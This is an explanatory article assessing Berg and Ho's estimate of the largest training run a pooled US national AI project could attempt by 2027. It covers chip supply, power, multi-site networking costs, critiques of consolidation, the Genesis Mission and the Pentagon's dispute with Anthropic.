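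The chips could sit idle while the sites exchange results over the network. In Epoch's example, the model has 72 trillion parameters and each training step takes about 4.8 seconds. The sites would have about a quarter of a second to exchange results if the delay is to stay within 5%, or at most five days on a 100-day run. Light travels the length of the fibre in only 24 milliseconds, so distance is a smaller problem than the volume of data, which requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

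Berg and Ho's run is four times as large. If both the model and its training data doubled in size, Epoch's method would allow about 3.4 seconds for each step, and each step would send twice as much data. The links would then need to carry roughly 16 petabits per second, which would cost perhaps $700 million for 23 sites. To reach 18.5 GW in total, each site would need an average of about 0.8 GW, roughly what Abilene has now.

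Developers have already trained models this way on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a run that one company coordinated across many sites. Microsoft is designing its Fairwater data centres to train models together across regions.

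A long-distance network adds points of failure and complicates the software, and some future training method might need more communication than fibre allows. Epoch therefore expects companies to prefer large single campuses for as long as they can get the power, and to split training across sites above about 10 GW. Its example also assumes identical Nvidia racks at every site. A pooled national fleet would mix Nvidia's chips with Google's and Amazon's, and using them together to train one model could be harder than connecting them. The fibre would have to be in the ground by September 2027, and Epoch lists permits for building across state lines as one of the main complications. A federal project could probably override those permit requirements more easily than it could find 18.5 GW of generating capacity for one site.

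## How was the estimate received, and would pooling speed up AI?

Berg and Ho's estimate seems to have drawn very little public response. The clearest response is *Could the U.S. Launch a Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence?*, a short item in Projects of AI, an AI newsletter that advertised an audience of just over 800 active readers. Its writer called the post a "bold blueprint" for a government megaproject, although Berg and Ho had written that it was "not a policy recommendation". The writer also named energy as the bottleneck, although Berg and Ho had concluded that chips would run short before power did. The item reported their 27 million H100-equivalents as 27 million actual chips.

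*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper from the same month, gives similar numbers, estimating that a training run of 1e29 FLOP could be possible by 2030 and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It proposes that the United States and its allies pool money for such runs, since even the largest companies would be "betting the company" on one. Companies have since raised money on that scale without allied governments, which weakens the case for pooling funds but not for pooling chips.

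### Doubts that Berg and Ho raise themselves

Berg and Ho give several reasons why their estimate might be too high, the first being that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. In mid-2025 a cutoff would have made the headline figure unreachable. The hardware then in the country was equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, enough on their assumptions for a run of only 1.5e28 FLOP. The risk to the estimate is much smaller now, because American companies have probably received about 27 million H100-equivalents. A blockade in 2027 would stop the stock from growing but leave enough chips for roughly the run that Berg and Ho described.

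They add that a war might make the government push harder for a national project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging AI development into a single effort might itself provoke China to blockade Taiwan.

Time is a harder problem than chips because developers have to test their methods in a series of smaller training runs before a very large one, and they need the results of each test to design the next. More money can pay for many tests at once, but it can't do much to shorten the series. Berg and Ho suggest that this step-by-step testing is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train, and needed far more human effort, than the company had expected.

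When Berg and Ho wrote, the project would have had about 27 months before it had to start a 100-day run. It could have scaled up from Grok 3 to 2e29 FLOP in four steps of a little under fivefold, with nine months for each of the three intermediate runs. That is faster than the industry's usual pace of about one such step a year, though not absurdly so. A project founded in December 2026 would have less than ten months. If GPT-6 Astra is the largest run so far, the project would need to scale up about 200-fold in that time, and even with one intermediate run, each step would be 14-fold. This doubt is much more serious now than when the post came out.

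Buying on such a scale would also raise chip prices, which the budget calculation leaves out. The size of the increase depends on whether the companies keep buying chips too. The Apollo-sized budget is about what they were already on course to spend, so if the project took over their orders, total demand would hardly change. If they kept buying as well, demand would roughly double, and factories could not expand fast enough to meet it. If prices doubled, the budget route would yield 6e28 FLOP instead of 1.2e29.

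Berg and Ho are also unsure whether a national project will ever happen. If it doesn't, the estimate would be much less useful, though not wrong, since it only describes how large a project could get if there were one.

### Would one project be faster?

Berg and Ho write that "it seems pretty clear" a unified project could substantially accelerate AI progress. Their calculation supports the narrower claim that one training run could be much larger than it otherwise would be. AI also improves through research, and merging several rival companies might slow that research.

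Forethought had weighed these effects seven months before the post. Combining everyone's computing power would speed up AI development, but more bureaucracy, less innovation and possible Chinese attempts to hold the project back would slow it down. Forethought's researchers say it is unclear whether the speedup or the slowdown would be larger.

In the online discussion of the note, one reader argued that it overlooked management. The reader said that the speed of an AI project depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to debug a training run or which research to drop, and that a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might still make less progress than a well-run one. A single project, the reader argued, would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. The reader also thought private capital could already fund AI on a very large scale,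 and guessed that full consolidation would be more likely to slow AI progress than speed it up. One of the note's authors replied that it did mention bureaucracy and lost innovation, but tentatively agreed with the guess. The author had not thought deeply about how much more computing power a central project would have, and could imagine changing their mind "if it were lots more".

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would allow a training run four to five times larger, a gain worth about a year of growth. This one-off gain would be easy to lose. If the merged project then advanced at 80% of the pace that competing companies would have kept up, after five years it would start to fall behind where they would have been. At 60%, this would take two and a half years, which is the time between the post and its deadline at the end of 2027. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because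 it counts a fivefold larger run as a full year of AI progress, when a normal year also brings better methods.

The companies' choices suggest that one enormous run isn't the quickest way to better AI. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, OpenAI could have used the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had in use at the end of 2025 for a 100-day run of about 1.2e28 FLOP, about 12 times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra. Instead, it used most of its chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments. A government could stop serving customers, but it would find experiments much harder to give up because the final run depends on their results.

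Historical comparisons depend on what was holding each field back. Another reader of Forethought's note pointed out that almost nobody in the West was working on an atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the gain came from doing the work at all. The same reader gave nuclear fusion as a counterexample, saying that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding concentrated on one reactor design and progress slowed sharply. Someone else replied that fusion was held back by the need for better magnets and materials. If so, the difficulty may have led to centralisation, rather than the other way round, which makes fusion weak evidence that merging would slow AI. The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that merging would help, since several rich and capable groups are already working on AI.

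An earlier paper, *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), examined when a government sprint towards AGI could succeed, meaning that it would compress a path of more than a decade into about three and a half years, the length of the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, the length of Apollo. According to the paper, success depends on how much of the problem people already know how to work on. If deep theoretical questions remain, a sprint is premature, and a larger training run would not necessarily answer them. When the paper was written, training GPT-3, the most startling recent advance, had cost an estimated $12 million, so an Apollo-sized budget would have transformed the field. American companies now spend more than such a budget on AI every year.

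A government could still help without pooling. In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham points to waits of up to seven years to connect a data centre to the grid in some places, and argues that no company can solve such problems alone. He wants a "National AGI Consortium" to coordinate permits, grid connections and shared research while private firms keep competing. One of his models is SEMATECH, a chip-industry partnership from the 1980s with a $200 million annual budget, half paid by the Defense Department and half by 14 companies. Pham would bar the consortium from developing its own AGI products. He calls this a national project, but it would lack the consolidation that Berg and Ho's estimate depends on.

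### Whether faster would be better

Forethought is more concerned about power than speed. Its best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose abuses and no competitive reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the government, and the researchers worry that a small group could use it to seize permanent control. Rules could limit these dangers, but the project might ignore them once it became very powerful.

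There are also serious arguments for pooling. Moving faster early on could give the United States a larger lead over China, and with it time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. One commenter also argued that every independent attempt to build AGI is another chance of producing a catastrophic system, which favours having few attempts under tight control. One project would probably be easier to guard than several, but it would also attract more determined spies.

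Berg and Ho's estimate helps with only one part of this dispute, the size of the American lead. A training run that arrived a year early would extend that lead by a year only if China didn't pool its own chips in response, and Forethought thinks China might.

### Is a national project coming?

Aschenbrenner expected the government to get involved in AGI because of its military importance. A critic replied in 2024 that, by this reasoning, there should also have been Manhattan Projects for electricity, steel and computing. Armies depend on all three, yet governments mostly buy them from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state controls. The disagreement is over whether an advanced AI model is more like a finished weapon or a general input that others must adapt before it has military value.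 If building the model is the hard part, a rival who stole it would gain a great deal, and the government would have a stronger reason to take control of its development.

Even a government that wanted control might not merge the companies. Forethought argues that rising costs will reduce the number of AGI projects, but not necessarily to one, because the market can support two as long as the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Defence contracts and partnerships could meet many of the government's security needs.

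The largest federal programme so far, the Genesis Mission, fits this description. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted in the Hamiltonian Journal article). The Department of Energy runs it, using the national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the first 278 projects in July 2026. The programme's goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid and designing weapons faster.

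Genesis has the first of Berg and Ho's three features, because the government started it, but it falls far short of the third. Even if the government spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 2% of their $244 billion Apollo-sized budget. By their formula, $5 billion would pay for a training run of about 6e26 FLOP, which is one and a half times Grok 3's compute and about a three-hundredth of the headline figure. In practice, the programme is funding research teams rather than one giant run.

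The Genesis Mission doesn't consolidate private computing power either. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's contribution equals 0.4% of what it planned to spend on computing in 2026. The companies are donating to a shared programme and keep control of their chips.

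The government has also threatened to force a company to cooperate. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give the military unrestricted use of its AI, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to military needs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) instead describes the second threat as using the software without the company's agreement.

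Anthropic objected to letting its AI decide to kill without human oversight, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk (Techdirt, *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic was among the companies contributing to Genesis.

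The dispute makes it easier to believe that a government would use the Defense Production Act against an AI company, but it has little else in common with Berg and Ho's project, which relies on the Act only for its power supply. The government started the confrontation, which loosely matches their first feature, but Hegseth was demanding the use of one company's model. Neither his threat nor the eventual penalty would have pooled chips or added public money for computing. Excluding one of the leading developers from military work takes the government further from a single project that includes them all.

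Some people want the government to go much further. By spring 2026, several senators had proposed bills directing federal agencies to study nationalising AI. In November, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urged the American left to support taking the AI companies from their owners. He considers the technology too dangerous to leave with them, and he isn't asking for a larger training run. Nationalisation of this kind would let the government consolidate computing, but the government could just as well use its control to slow development.

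### How much depends on the Manhattan comparison?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds one comparison partly helpful, between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose decisions could also eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas the harm from an AI model comes later, when people misuse it after its developer releases it. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

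Her argument doesn't affect the estimate's arithmetic. Berg and Ho based their headline budget on Apollo, which wasn't a weapons programme, and the number of chips that budget could buy doesn't depend on whether AI resembles a bomb.

The concern about individual power is relevant to consolidation, since a national project would leave decisions about the most capable models to even fewer people. Gibbons's wish for more time also conflicts with the project's purpose, which is to produce a much larger model sooner. But the comparison probably matters most for political support, which Berg and Ho assume. Officials have used the Manhattan Project to argue for urgency and public money, and would find a programme of this size much harder to justify if Congress stopped believing that AI was the next atomic bomb.
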